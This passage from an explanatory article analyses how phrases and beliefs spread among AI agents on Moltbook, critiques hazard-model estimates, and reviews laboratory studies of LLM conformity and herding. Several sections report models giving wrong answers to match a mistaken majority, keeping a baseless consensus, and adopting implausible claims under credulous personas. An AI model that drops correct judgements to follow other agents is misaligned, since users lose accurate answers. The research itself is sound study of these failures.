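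A separate problem is that people and agents don't check their feeds continuously. Five contacts may share an item between visits, and a researcher will then record an adoption after five exposures even if one would have been enough. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, found this uncertainty in about 20% of adoptions across 50 large hashtag cascades on Twitter. For two in five hashtags, the conclusion about whether reinforcement helped depended on how they handled the uncertain cases. Studies of agents that wake every half hour or every few hours, as many on Moltbook do, are likely to have the same problem.

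Yee and Koh's regression fits a single curve to all agents and phrases, so all these problems may affect it. The differences between phrases are probably the most serious. Agents see common phrases often and are likely to write them anyway, while they rarely see or write obscure ones. Suppose that, without any copying, 1% of agents would write a phrase they had seen once and 50% would write one they had seen 20 times. The pooled curve would rise steeply with exposure even though exposure had no effect.

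Fitting a separate curve for each phrase would remove this problem, and grouping agents by how much they post would reduce another. Tang and colleagues propose a more general method that fits mixtures of one, two or more curves and keeps an extra curve only if it improves predictions for individuals left out of the fit. It correctly distinguished one complex contagion from two simple ones in their simulations, but they haven't yet shown that it works on real data. Researchers studying AI agents can also avoid pooling by measuring how a single model responds under controlled conditions, as in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026).

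## What can a Cox hazard model say about adoption?

A Cox model can show whether agents that have seen an item more often adopt it sooner than other agents that could have adopted it at the same moment, but it can't show by itself that the exposures caused the difference. In Yee and Koh's Cox model of Moltbook, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, whereas in their logistic regression adoption rises over the first 22 exposures. Based on the published totals, the Cox result seems to come more from how the data table was built and from differences between agents than from agents tiring of repetition.

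### Waiting times and agents that never adopt

The Cox model belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen. Survival analysis gets its name from medical studies of how long patients live. Here the event is an agent's first use of a phrase, and time might be measured from when the phrase first appears on the site.

Most agents don't use a given phrase during the study. Yee and Koh's data end on 20 February, so an agent that had not used a phrase by then might have used it the next day, or never. Its waiting time is *right-censored*, meaning that researchers know only that it is longer than the period they observed. Leaving these agents out would make adoption look fast and universal, because only adopters would remain. Treating them as agents that would never adopt would also be wrong, especially for an agent that joined on 19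 February and had one day to adopt. Survival analysis keeps each agent in the calculation for as long as researchers observed it.

The *risk set* at time t consists of the agents under observation that have not yet adopted but could. The hazard, h(t), is the adoption rate per agent in this set. If 1,000 agents have not adopted a tip at noon and 20 of them adopt it in the next hour, the hazard is about 0.02 per hour.

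Who belongs in the risk set depends on how the item spreads. *Exposure, hazard, and survival analysis of diffusion on social networks* (Wu, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) analyses a trial in Honduras that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. People passed on numbered tickets that the recipients could exchange for the product. Nobody could adopt without a ticket, so a person entered the risk set only when a contact had one to give. On Moltbook, an agent can write a common phrase without having seen it there, so agents with no exposures also belong in the risk set.

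### How the model uses each adoption

The Cox model gives each agent the hazard

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(*b* *x*(t))

where *x*(t) is the number of exposures the agent has had by time t, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which applies to an agent with none. Each further exposure multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*), the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means that agents with more exposures adopt faster.

To estimate *b*, a researcher goes through the adoptions one at a time. Given that somebody in the risk set adopted at that moment, how likely was it to be the agent that did? Multiplying these probabilities together gives the partial likelihood:

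L(*b*) = Π [ exp(*b* *x*ᵢ(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(*b* *x*ⱼ(tᵢ)) ]

The product runs over the adoptions, where agent i adopts at time tᵢ, and the sum runs over every agent j in the risk set at that time. The estimate is the value of *b* that maximizes L(*b*). The baseline hazard multiplies both the top and the bottom of each fraction, so it cancels. An outage or a burst of news that changes every agent's hazard by the same factor therefore does not affect the estimate.

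Suppose three agents with 0, 1 and 2 exposures are in the risk set, and one of them adopts. The table shows each agent's chance of being the one that adopted, for three hazard ratios.

| Hazard ratio | Agent with 0 exposures | Agent with 1 | Agent with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.528 | 55% | 29% | 15% |

If the agent with no exposures adopts, that is evidence for a low hazard ratio. The next adoption may be evidence for a high one, and the estimate is the ratio that best fits all the adoptions.

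Researchers usually report two checks on the fit. One is *concordance*, the share of pairs of agents in which the model gave the earlier adopter the higher hazard. It counts only pairs in which one agent is known to have adopted before the other. A concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The *Schoenfeld test* checks whether *b* stays constant over time. For each adoption, it subtracts the model's predicted average exposure count from the adopter's actual count. With a hazard ratio of 0.528, the prediction for the three agents above is 0.60 exposures. If the agent with no exposures adopts, the difference is −0.60. If these differences drift up or down over time, *b* is not constant. A high p-value means that the test found no clear drift.

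### The Moltbook estimate

Yee and Sharma fitted the Moltbook model to a sample of 100 cascades, because using all 10,323 would have taken too much computation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Observations (rows of data) | 286,125 |
| Adoptions | 123,590 |
| Coefficient *b* | −0.638 (standard error 0.003) |
| Hazard ratio | 0.528 |
| Concordance | 0.775 |

Taken literally, a hazard ratio of 0.528 per exposure means that five more exposures would cut the hazard by about 96% (0.528^5 ≈ 0.041), and ten would cut it by 99.8%.

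Yee and Sharma regard this as confirming the saturation they found with logistic regression. But under saturation each exposure adds less than the one before, while a hazard ratio below 1 means that each exposure lowers the hazard. They also suggest that an agent may have already processed the content, making later exposures effectively invisible to it. An invisible exposure would leave the hazard unchanged, with a ratio of 1, rather than cut it nearly in half.

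The two fits are hard to reconcile even if one describes the hazard and the other describes cumulative adoption. Suppose exposures arrive at a steady pace, the baseline hazard is constant, and 1% of agents adopt after the first exposure. With a hazard ratio of 0.528, another 0.53% adopt after the second and 0.28% after the third, and the total never exceeds about 2.1%. The logistic curve also begins near 1% but reaches 22%. The baseline hazard would have to roughly double with each exposure to close that gap.

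The checks are inconclusive. A concordance of 0.775 means that early adopters mostly had fewer exposures than agents that adopted later, which could happen for several reasons. For the Schoenfeld test, Yee and Sharma say only that p was above 0.05, while Yee and Koh give 0.15. With 123,590 adoptions, a p-value of 0.15 implies a correlation of only about 0.004 between the Schoenfeld residuals and time. That is a surprisingly steady effect for a site that shut down and restarted during those weeks. The test also checks only whether the effect changes over time, not whether the first exposure and the tenth have different effects.

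The standard error is probably also much too small. It is calculated as if the adoptions were independent, but the same agents appear in many cascades and the phrases can overlap.

### Did the model follow each agent's exposures?

The two regressions must have used quite different data. In the Cox data, 43% of the rows end in adoption. A logistic regression's average prediction equals the share of adopters in the data it was fitted to. The Moltbook curve never rises above 22.3%, so adopters must have made up less than 22.3% of its data.

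The Cox sample also has oddly many adoptions, an average of 1,236 per cascade, although the mean cascade size is 322.5 agents. The sample may have happened to include several of the largest cascades, or it may have counted repeated uses as adoptions, in which case agents stayed in the risk set after adopting.

A bigger problem is that the risk sets must have combined different cascades, so the model compared an agent that adopted one phrase with agents that had not yet adopted some other phrase. Yee and Sharma report a log partial likelihood of −1,485,501. Dividing this by the number of adoptions gives −12.02, so the fitted model gave a typical adopter a probability of about 1 in 166,000. Setting *b* = 0 is equivalent to choosing at random from the risk set, and the best fit can't do worse than that, so the typical risk set must have had at least 166,000 rows. The study had only 90,704 agents,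 too few to fill a risk set of that size from a single cascade.

The same figure suggests that the exposure counts were rarely updated. Yee and Sharma write that they updated exposure at each event, which is usually done by splitting an agent's history into successive rows, one for each exposure count, with only one of those rows in the risk set at a time. But here most of the rows were in the risk set together. If each agent adopts a phrase only once and then leaves the risk set, the data must have started with at least about 230,000 agent-phrase pairs. That is an average of at most about 1.2 rows per pair, while an agent whose exposures rose from zero to ten would normally need eleven.

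This is an inference from a few published totals, and the code could show it is wrong. If it is right, it could explain the negative coefficient on its own. Suppose three agents see a phrase once an hour and adopt it after one, two and three hours. At any moment, the agents still waiting have had the same number of exposures, so a correct analysis finds no effect. But if the table lists only each agent's final count, the agents have counts of 1, 2 and 3 from the start, and the one with the lowest count always adopts next. The fit then shows a strong negative effect with perfect concordance, but only because agents that wait longer see more posts.

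### Agents that have stopped reading

Some agents with many exposures may not have been reading. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 39% of agents in its dataset posted no more than once in Moltbook's first twelve days. The real share was probably lower, because the dataset has about half of the posts from that period. Some of these agents may have kept reading without posting, but others had presumably left.

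If every matching post on the site counts as an exposure, an agent's count keeps rising after its owner switches it off. The agent collects hundreds of exposures and never adopts, which makes repeated exposure appear to discourage adoption. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing agents from the risk set after their last recorded activity. That doesn't fully solve it, because agents that leave may differ from those that stay, and a silent agent may still be reading.

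### The most susceptible agents adopt first

Even with perfect records, a mix of susceptible and resistant agents can make the hazard fall, just as it can make a pooled response curve decline. Suppose half the agents adopt with probability 0.5 at each exposure and the other half with probability 0.05. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such agents.

| Exposure | Susceptible agents left | Resistant agents left | Pooled hazard |
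|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 500 | 500 | 0.275 |
| 2nd | 250 | 475 | 0.205 |
| 3rd | 125 | 451 | 0.148 |
| 4th | 63 | 429 | 0.107 |

No agent's response has changed, but a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that each exposure cuts the hazard by about 27%.

A more uneven population gives a result very close to Moltbook's. If 10% of agents adopt with probability 0.5 at each exposure and the rest never adopt, the pooled hazard falls from 0.050 at the first exposure to 0.026 at the second and 0.014 at the third, a ratio of about 0.52 each time. On Moltbook, an agent whose owner told it to promote a token might adopt the token's slogan at once, while most other agents would never adopt it.

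This kind of selection can explain a falling hazard but not a rising logistic curve. One possible explanation for the rise is that agents both see and write common phrases more often. Both patterns can exist in the same data, so the sign of the result may depend on which agents and phrases the researcher compares.

### Replies within seconds

Eziz's study of Moltbook's first week applied survival analysis to replies instead of adoptions. Eziz measured the time from each of 223,316 comments to its first direct reply, and treated comments without one as censored when the data ended. A reply came within five minutes for 9.42% of comments and within an hour for 9.82%. The one-hour figure is higher than the share of comments with any reply in the data, 9.60%, because it leaves out unanswered comments that were less than an hour old when the data ended.

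Replies came almost immediately or not at all. Of those that came, 90% arrived within 50 seconds and 98% within five minutes. Eziz fitted a hazard that decays exponentially with the comment's age *s*:

h(*s*) = α exp(−β*s*)

The estimated half-life, ln 2/β, was 0.69 minutes, or about 41 seconds. The same method gave 2.6 hours for a sample of discussions from six Reddit communities.

The curve fits the Moltbook data badly. It predicts a median delay of 40 seconds for the comments that received replies, but the actual median was 4.55 seconds. Eziz therefore treats the half-life as a secondary diagnostic and relies more on the raw percentages.

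The selection problem also affects the half-life. About 85% of the comments were in casual submolts, where 11% received a reply and 90% of replies came within 25 seconds. In technical submolts, fewer than 2% received a reply, and it took over seven minutes for 90% of replies to arrive. Comments likely to get a quick reply soon drop out of the risk set, so the pooled hazard would fall even if no individual comment became less likely to get a reply as it aged. Eziz notes that ranking, moderation or scheduled batches of activity could produce similar timing.

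The week-long archive has no comments for a stretch of nearly 42 hours, although it recorded 38,166 posts in that time. Before the gap, only 30 of 2,856 comments received replies, with a median delay of almost nine minutes. The rapid replies therefore come almost entirely from the two and a half days after the gap.

The timing of replies matters for how researchers count exposures, even though a reply is not an adoption. If agents respond to a post while it is in the context window and rarely afterwards, a post from last week should count less than one the agent is reading now. A cumulative count weights them equally. Researchers could instead count exposures in the current session or the past hour, and test whether older exposures also help predict adoption.

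### Better models for the same data

Several changes to the model would make the Moltbook estimate more informative, even without new data:

- **A separate baseline for each phrase.** Each adopter is then compared only with agents that could have adopted the same phrase, so common and obscure phrases no longer mix.
- **A random effect for each agent.** This is an extra factor that raises or lowers an agent's hazard for every phrase. Researchers can estimate it because each agent encounters many phrases, and an agent that picks up nearly everything will show it. Phrases can have random effects too, if researchers prefer that to separate baselines.
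- **A separate effect for each number of exposures.** A single coefficient forces the hazard to rise forever or fall forever. If it rises for three exposures and then declines, as it did for hashtags on Twitter, one coefficient can't show that.
- **Discrete time.** Agents check the site at intervals, so a natural unit is the visit. At each visit, a logistic model estimates the chance of adoption from everything the agent could have seen since the last one. The order of posts between visits then doesn't matter.

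A random effect for each agent would not account for every hidden difference between agents. An agent interested in cryptocurrency may adopt a token's slogan quickly but be slow to adopt anything else, so the model would also need to let each agent's susceptibility vary by topic.

### Advertising and antibiotics

In a hazard model, a common cause can easily look like contagion, as a well-known example from medicine shows. In the 1950s, Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities came to prescribe a new antibiotic, tetracycline. Their study became a standard example of an innovation spreading through social contacts.

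Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalysed the data with a discrete-time hazard model, using 17 monthly observations of 121 doctors, 105 of whom adopted the drug. The model controlled for each doctor's age, scientific outlook, hospital position and number of journals, and for the summer months, when infections are less common. They measured exposure to colleagues in four ways. At first they found contagion with all four measures, and the most exposed doctors had two to three times the odds of adopting that unexposed doctors had.

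Van den Bulte and Lilien then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, with the effect of each advertisement fading by 25% a month. None of the four contagion effects remained significant, but advertising by Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, was significant. Lederle had budgeted for an average of two mailings a week to every doctor in the country.

They also tested for hidden differences between doctors and found no significant sign of them. Still, the correlation between exposure to colleagues and Lederle's advertising was 0.68 to 0.80, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 121 doctors. The new analysis removes the evidence for contagion, but it doesn't prove that the doctors had no influence on one another. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found contagion in another market even after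 controlling for marketing.

On Moltbook, the equivalent of Lederle's advertising might be a news story or a new version of the instruction file. A Cox model removes the effect of such shocks if it measures time by calendar date and the shocks affect all agents equally. If it measures time from each phrase's first appearance and pools phrases that began on different days, the shocks still affect the estimate.

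### Assigning exposure at random

Random assignment controls for common causes that nobody has thought to measure. Aral and Walker, in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012), used it with a Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the application, it notified a random selection of their friends. Over 44 days, 7,730 users generated 41,686 notifications, and 976 of their 1.3 million friends adopted the application.

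Aral and Walker used a proportional hazards model in which the number of notifications changed over time. It had separate terms for friends who would have adopted anyway and for those who responded to a notification. They let the effect of a notification vary with the characteristics of the sender and the recipient. For example, a notification raised the hazard less for people over 31 than for people who did not give their age. In a study of agents, the underlying language model could take the place of age.

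Randomisation doesn't fully solve the problem of susceptible agents adopting first. It makes the groups alike at the start, but the agents still in the risk set after three exposures are no longer a random sample. It is safer to assign different numbers of exposures in advance and compare the total share of each group that adopts. In the example with equal numbers of susceptible and resistant agents, 27.5% of those assigned one exposure would adopt, compared with 42.4% of those assigned two, so the second exposure raises adoption even though the pooled hazard falls.

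Moltbook's operators could assign exposure to an invented word in this way. They could also stagger the first exposures and compare agents that have already had one with agents still waiting. If each copy of the word had a slightly different spelling, the spelling would work like the Honduran tickets and show which copy an agent had picked up.

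## How many peers does it take to persuade an AI agent?

In laboratory tests, one peer can be enough to persuade an AI agent, but sometimes even ten fail. The number depends on how plausible the claim is, who the peers are and, above all, what the agent is told in its instructions about trusting others. Nobody has randomly assigned exposures on Moltbook, but laboratory researchers can set the number of peers in the prompt and see how the agent's answer changes.

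In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Tathagata Banerjee (not the Banerjee of the 1992 herding model) and Nima Moghaddas gave a language model a persona, a claim and a sentence about its ten peers, for example that three had accepted the claim and the other seven had not weighed in. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

Before a language model writes anything, it gives each possible next piece of text a score, called a logit. If the scores for the two answers are ℓ_A and ℓ_D, the probability of adoption, leaving all other answers aside, is

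p = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_D − ℓ_A))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of ADOPT, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated this probability for every number of peers from 0 to 10. They defined the threshold as the number of peers at which the probability crosses 50%, estimating between whole numbers. If ten peers were not enough, they set the threshold to 11.

The claims were about the next day's temperature in Boston: 22°C (plausible), 35°C (borderline) or 45°C (implausible). The model could not look up the answer, and the topic raises no moral issue that might sway the model. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, is small, with about three billion parameters. Banerjee and Moghaddas repeated the tests with Mistral-7B, and also asked Qwen about commutes into Boston of 35 minutes, three hours and six hours.

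### S-shaped curves

In every case, the response curve was S-shaped. The first few peers made little difference, the next few made a large one, and after that most of the probability had already shifted. Less plausible claims needed more peers:

| Model and topic | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, temperature | 2.1 peers | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, commute | 3.3 peers | 3.6 | 7.1 |

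The source mattered as much as the claim. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature after 3 professional meteorologists accepted it, but needed 9.4 peers "known for spreading rumors". It also needed many more peers to accept 22°C when the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap as background.

The persona had the strongest effect. With a "hardened" or "skeptical" persona, Qwen never adopted any claim, even when all ten peers supported it. With a "credulous" persona, it adopted both plausible and implausible claims when a single peer supported them. Plausibility made a difference only with the "trusting" persona.

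These results partly measure how well the model follows instructions. The hardened persona's prompt describes someone who is barely affected by peer opinion. The trusting persona's prompt, which Banerjee and Moghaddas used for most of their tests, includes the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". That sentence nearly describes a threshold, so the prompt may partly explain the S-shape.

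An S-shaped curve also doesn't show that a model is giving in to the crowd, because an ideal reasoner can produce one too. Suppose that a claim has a 3% chance of being true, and that each peer judges it independently and is right 70% of the time. Each peer that accepts the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An ideal reasoner would then give the claim a probability of 7% after one acceptance, 28% after three, 68% after five and 96% after eight. A more plausible claim would have the same curve shifted to the left.

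### One dimension?

Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity they call coherence, which is how well the claim fits with what the model already treats as true. They measured the threshold for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas, and found that a single dimension explained 98% of the variance.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds. The calculation put the nine thresholds for each claim in a row and subtracted the row's average, which removed the overall effect of plausibility. The 98% is the share of the remaining variance explained by a single pattern common to the three rows. It means that a combination of source and persona that raised the threshold for one claim also raised it for the other two. With only three rows, a single pattern always explains at least a third of the variance, and personas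 as different as the credulous and the hardened could bring the figure close to 100% almost by themselves.

In a second, more informative test, Banerjee and Moghaddas predicted each threshold by adding separate effects for the claim, the source and the persona. These predictions explained 92% of the variance for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. The three factors can therefore largely make up for one another. For example, an expert source can compensate for an implausible claim.

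### Thirty agents on a network

To see what happens when agents influence one another, Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 of them on a network and made a few believe the claim. At each step, the software counted how many of an undecided agent's contacts believed the claim, converted the count to a number out of ten and asked the model for a decision. An agent with two believers among six contacts would read that three of its ten peers had accepted the claim.

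They compared clustered networks with random ones, as Centola had done with people. Agents had six contacts on average, and 12% of them believed the claim at the start. Across 100 runs of each kind with a claim of 36°C, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing it in the clustered networks and 43% in the random ones. Clustered networks had an advantage here too, but the results overlapped considerably. If one run of each kind were picked at random, the clustered network would have the larger cascade a little over two-thirds of the time.

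| | Qwen, temperature | Mistral, temperature | Qwen, commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final believers, clustered | 67% | 83% | 62% |
| Final believers, random | 43% | 65% | 48% |

The advantage applies to borderline claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose these because very plausible claims spread everywhere and very implausible ones hardly spread at all.

Near the tipping point, runs with the same claim, model and settings could also have opposite outcomes. In some runs nearly every agent came to believe the claim, and in others few did. For Mistral, this happened at around 34°C. The tipping point for commutes was about four hours.

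The simulation made cascades larger by asking undecided agents again at each of 15 steps, even if none of their contacts had changed their minds. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting each time would have a 54% chance of adopting by the end. An agent that remembered its earlier refusals might answer more consistently.

### Consensus that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus lasts after the pressure that created it is removed. They added permanent believers, or "zealots", raising their share of the population from zero to 40% and then lowering it back to zero. In this test, ordinary agents could abandon the claim as well as adopt it, and they used a separate prompt to ask believers whether they would keep believing it. Once the whole population believed the claim, the agents kept believing it after the zealots were gone.

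The share of believers was therefore higher on the way down than on the way up. Measured as an area on a graph, the gap was 0.067 for the plausible temperature, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one. It was widest for the implausible claim because that claim needed far more zealots to take hold. All three claims stayed at full adoption on the way down, so the gap doesn't show that agents held on to the implausible one more firmly.

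The agents had no evidence except one another's beliefs. They never saw a thermometer reading from the next day, and at full consensus each prompt told them that all ten peers still accepted the claim. The experiment shows that a consensus can sustain itself in a closed group, but not that it would last if the agents saw evidence against the claim.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found similar persistence with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In one test, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 running on Gemma 3 27B. The group switched to the opinion the model normally disfavours and kept it after the stubborn agents left. When the topic was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's preference was too strong. Groups running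 on Gemma could reach a lasting consensus against the model's preference on more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

### Majorities and group size

A simpler version of this experiment removes the model's own preference. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two neutral options, with no reason to favour either. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. The probability of choosing option A closely followed

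P = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where *m* is the share of agents in favour of A minus the share in favour of B. The strength of the pull towards the majority is β, which the researchers call the *majority force*. The table shows the probability that an agent chooses A for three values of β.

| Majority force β | 60% of agents favour A | 80% favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% |
| 4 | 83% | 99% |

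At β = 1, an agent picks each option with a probability roughly equal to the share of agents who currently hold it, and small majorities don't grow systematically. When β is above 1, each choice tends to enlarge the majority. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, so a 60% majority had less influence in a large group than in a small one. The largest group that could reliably agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A response curve measured with ten peers may therefore not apply to a thousand. Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, describes another study in which groups of agents using the same model and given the same task reached opposite outcomes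 solely because the groups differed in size.

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the set-up had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". When agents have no other basis for choosing, following the majority is a sensible way to agree, but it is more worrying when an agent already has the right answer.

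### When the majority is wrong

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants gave that answer too. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts this experiment for 12 open models that can read images. The researchers used only images that a model always judged correctly on its own, then told it that other participants had chosen the wrong answer.

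With most models, the chance of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of these participants increased to ten, and in some cases it approached 100%. A few of the larger models levelled off after three or four, as people do, although people typically level off at an error rate of only 30% to 40%. Several other factors changed the effect:

- **Disagreement.** Conformity fell sharply when even 20% of the other participants gave the right answer, and almost disappeared when half did.
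- **Difficulty.** The harder the images were to tell apart, the more the models conformed. Models that were more confident in the right answer did not consistently conform less.
- **Source.** Models conformed more to scientists, judges and police officers than to unnamed participants, and less to children and chatbots.
- **Group membership.** Conformity was up to 60% higher when the others belonged to the model's own group, even if the group was only an arbitrary letter.
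- **Publicity.** Most models conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer.

Because chatbots have little influence, agents on sites like Moltbook, where every participant is an AI agent, may give each other's views less weight than these experiments with unnamed participants suggest. However, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that a majority without credentials had more influence on a model that also lacked them, while a majority with credentials was influential whether or not the model had them.

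### Does it matter that the prompt states the count?

An agent on a social site usually comes across its peers' posts one at a time, and may have forgotten the first by the time it reaches the seventh. It rarely sees a total, such as seven of ten peers accepting a claim. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, criticises experiments that put such totals into the prompt, because the agents never interact. In 50.6% of the prompts, the instructions constrained behaviour enough to determine the outcome in advance. Recent models given the instructions for these experiments correctly identified what was being tested in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises Asch's experiment may reproduce its famous result instead of responding to the peers.

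Agents also conform when they have to work out the others' views for themselves. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private opinion took part in a group conversation. The original prompt told dissenting agents that the others seemed supportive and gave them the goal of fitting in. Removing the statement about the others reduced conformity by an average of only 3 percentage points across eight models, and removing the goal reduced it by 14. Some conformity remained when the prompt included neither. The agents also underestimated how much of the group privately opposed the view under discussion. The true share was 80%, and their estimates were 14 to 38 points too low.

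Agents can therefore conform without being told how many peers hold a view, but a threshold of 3 or 9.4 peers may not apply to agents that read posts in a feed. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents also had to answer in one word without reasoning, so they had no chance to examine a claim before accepting it.

### Peers against private evidence

In economics, an agent herds when it follows others even though its own evidence points the other way. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested for this by repeating an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals, using four language models in their place, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value, saw how others had traded and decided what to do.

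The models traded in line with their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded it in favour of the trading history in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did, they tended to trade against the trend. They relied too heavily on their own signals, since the trading history also contained useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models gave the history more weight but still tended not to follow the herd.

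This seems to contradict *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, in which models gave advisers too much weight when every source was barely better than chance. But that paper presented others' choices as the verdicts of equally experienced experts, while the other experiment presented them as a market's trading history. The models in *Disentangling* also used the evidence quite well overall. When the evidence favoured one option by a single clue or verdict, they chose it 85% to 94% of the time, and when the margin was larger, they almost always did.

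Hashemi and colleagues had AI agents choose songs, using the newest models in any of these social-influence experiments, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the most recommended songs were listed first, GPT-5 agents departed from their independent choices about as much as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. Across the 13 models, more capable ones tended to herd less, with a correlation of −0.85 between herding and a general capability index.

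But low susceptibility did not make the outcome reliable. In all 13 populations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Results from models as small as Qwen2.5-3B probably overstate how easily a stronger model follows others when it has its own basis for a decision. They are less informative about cases where it has no such basis. In the experiment with neutral options, the more capable models followed the majority more closely.

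### Copying without much benefit

Copying others can be useful if agents copy the right ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested this with a search game that earlier researchers had run with people. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, looked for the highest payoff on a 101-by-101 grid. In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose a point and then saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours.

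He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it was within three grid units of a neighbour's previous choice.

| Players | Choices that copied a neighbour | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Language model, standard prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first choice | 86% | 0.42 |
| Two statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

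The figures for the language models probably include a good deal of accidental copying. With the standard prompt, almost every agent started at the exact centre of the grid, so an agent that stayed near its first choice counted as copying. By the last round, agents were typically only two or three units apart, so an agent that repeated its own choice would often count as copying too.

The weak link between the agents' copying and their payoffs is harder to explain away. The search programs copied about as often as the agents with the standard prompt, but the programs' copying was closely related to their payoffs. He and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly copied positions without giving enough weight to their payoffs. Telling agents to choose their first point at random increased the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the effect of the choice of network.

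*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in a different game. With two of the three models tested, agents that could observe their peers did no better than agents working alone at equal cost, and with the third they did worse. A simple program without a language model did benefit from observing peers, so the peers' behavior contained useful information.

### Belief, wording and phrases

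The laboratory curves are S-shaped, agents on the small wiki copied wording almost in proportion to how often it was used, and Yee and Koh reported that adoption on Moltbook levels off. These results may be compatible, because the agents were making different decisions.

| Setting | The agent's decision | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whether to accept a claim | How many of ten peers accepted it |
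| Wiki | Which of two forms to write | Each form's share of the examples on the page |
| Moltbook | Whether to use a phrase at all | How many times the phrase had appeared earlier |

It makes sense for an agent to wait until enough peers accept a claim before accepting it, because the claim could be false. An agent choosing between "R4" and "#4" has to write one of them, and neither is wrong, so even a slight majority among its peers can determine which it picks. On Moltbook, nobody asks the agent to decide anything, so it can read a phrase fifty times, have no objection to it and still never have a reason to use it.

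The curves are also more similar than they look. In the majority-force formula, β = 1 gives nearly proportional copying unless one option is very dominant, and higher values give a steeper S-shape. The same agent could have a β near 1 for wording and a much higher β for beliefs.

Pooling different kinds of agents could also make adoption appear to saturate. If 20% of agents were credulous, 30% trusting and 50% hardened, adoption of a plausible claim would level off at 50% however many peers accepted it, even though no individual agent's curve levels off there. Such a mixture is likely on Moltbook, where owners write their own agents' instructions.

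The early rise in Yee and Koh's fitted curve resembles the laboratory curves, but this is weak evidence that the same process produced both. Each laboratory prompt stated the number of peers, while agents on Moltbook may have missed many of the posts counted as exposures.

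## Can a cascade be predicted from single agents and their network?

A cascade can be predicted from single agents and their network, at least in simulations where agents respond only to how many of their contacts have shared a post. Before anyone shares the post, researchers can measure how a single agent responds and use that, with a map of who follows whom, to calculate how far the post will spread. Agents with memories, different underlying models or changing feeds are harder to predict, because their responses depend on many more things.

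### When one seed is enough

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each agent a threshold, the fraction of its contacts that must adopt an item before the agent does. Suppose the threshold is 40% and six agents form a ring, each in contact with the two beside it. When one agent adopts the item, half of each neighbour's contacts have adopted it, so the neighbours adopt it too and the item spreads around the whole ring. If each agent is also linked to the one opposite, everyone has three contacts. A single adopter is then only a third of any agent's contacts, which is below the threshold, so the extra links keep the item from spreading beyond the first agent.

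An agent is *vulnerable* if one adopting contact is enough to make it adopt. On a large random network, a tiny seed can start a *global* cascade, one that reaches a sizeable share of the whole network, only if

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *v*ₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

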